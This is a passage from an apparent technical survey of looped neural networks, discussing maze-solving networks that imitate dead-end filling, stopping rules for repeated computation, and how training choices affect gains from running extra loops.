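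The failures on circular routes suggest that Bansal and colleagues' network had learned dead-end filling, the method described earlier for loop-free mazes. A circular route has no dead end, so the method leaves the whole circle in its answer, and the network usually did the same. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling, including the mistakes, on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. Running the network for more loops provides the extra rounds of filling that larger mazes need, but no number of rounds removes a circle. The match is incomplete, however, because the network has trouble with a start that has several exits, while dead-end filling does not.

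Training on more varied mazes helped networks handle circular routes but reduced the gain from extra loops. Knutson and colleagues opened each wall in the training mazes with 1% probability, so that about one maze in seven contained a circular route, and overall accuracy rose sharply. But the more circular routes the training mazes contained, the worse the networks did on larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer identify a method that matched the networks' outputs.

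### When should the network stop?

A common stopping rule ends the computation when the hidden state stops changing. Bansal and colleagues' network would often run forever under this rule. Knutson and colleagues ran it for more than 3,000 loops and found that its hidden state ended up alternating between two points on most mazes, including all 100 mazes of size 39×39. The answers were still correct, because the output layer gave the same path for both states.

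The rules in Looped Actor, *FlexLoop* and the robot policy avoid this problem by comparing outputs, but they can stop too early because an output may stay the same between loops before important information has reached it. In the five-square corridor, value iteration needs four updates to tell left from right at square 1. An agent there would have the same policy after the second update as after the first, so it would stop two updates too early and guess. A minimum number of loops prevents this only when the reward is close enough to affect the policy within that minimum.

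Learned stopping rules can fail in a similar way. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained looped transformers, again on correct answers, to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. One version learned when to stop, with a penalty for each extra step. It averaged about 3 steps when the points were one link apart, but only about 4.5 when they were 8 to 12 links apart, where it did no better than guessing. Because of the penalty, it had learned to use a number of steps suited to the short paths in training.

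### What a gain requires

A network can gain from running more loops than it was trained with, even if the loop count was fixed during training. *Random Recursive Models* (Mohamud and Ravanelli, October 2026) trained a supervised network that picks one of its two transformer layers at random for each step. On Maze-Hard, which has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes, the network always trained with 16 steps and solved 82.9% of test mazes. With 24 steps and the same weights, it solved 87.1%, and accuracy then levelled off. The paper's ± figures come from repeated tests of one trained network, so they don't show how much the gain would vary between training runs. Choosing layers at random may partly substitute for random loop counts, because the network can't learn a fixed function for each step. The network still depended on depth, since its accuracy fell with fewer than 16 steps.

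Updates must be stable so that extra loops do no damage, but they must also preserve enough information for a long computation. Chen's main network has a gate that initially keeps 88% of the old state at each step. Removing the gate hardly changed average accuracy on unfamiliar graph problems, but accuracy then varied far more between training runs, from 62% to 76%. With the gate, the standard version solved paths of up to 8 links and failed at 10 however many steps it took. A wider version reached 84% at 10 links, so extra loops can't always make up for a hidden state that is too small.

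Chen's graph task also shows most directly that extra steps help only when the problem requires them. Each step passes information along only one link, so a path of eight links needs eight steps. With one step fewer, accuracy is at chance, and steps beyond the eighth change little. Mohamud and Ravanelli similarly saw gains from more steps on hard Sudoku puzzles, from 87.2% to 89.2%, but not on image classification, where a network trained with 8 steps got worse when it ran much longer.

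Training a policy to produce useful outputs in early loops may make its later loops less capable. When Chen trained the network to answer correctly after every step, accuracy on 10-link paths fell from 84% to chance. The network scored about 65% on 12-link paths after a single step, too early to have traced any of them, so it had apparently learned a shortcut such as counting links. The 5,000-iteration value iteration network likewise did worse when it had to give the right move at every iteration. Training early loops to copy later ones is less strict than requiring the right answer from the first loop, but it also encourages early answers, which may be why too much of it hurt the IRU policies on unfamiliar tasks. A policy meant to run beyond its trained depth might do better if it were trained with random loop counts and rewarded only for its final output. The unfamiliar four-box tasks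 would be a good test of this, since policies trained with ten loops already do better there than policies trained with five.
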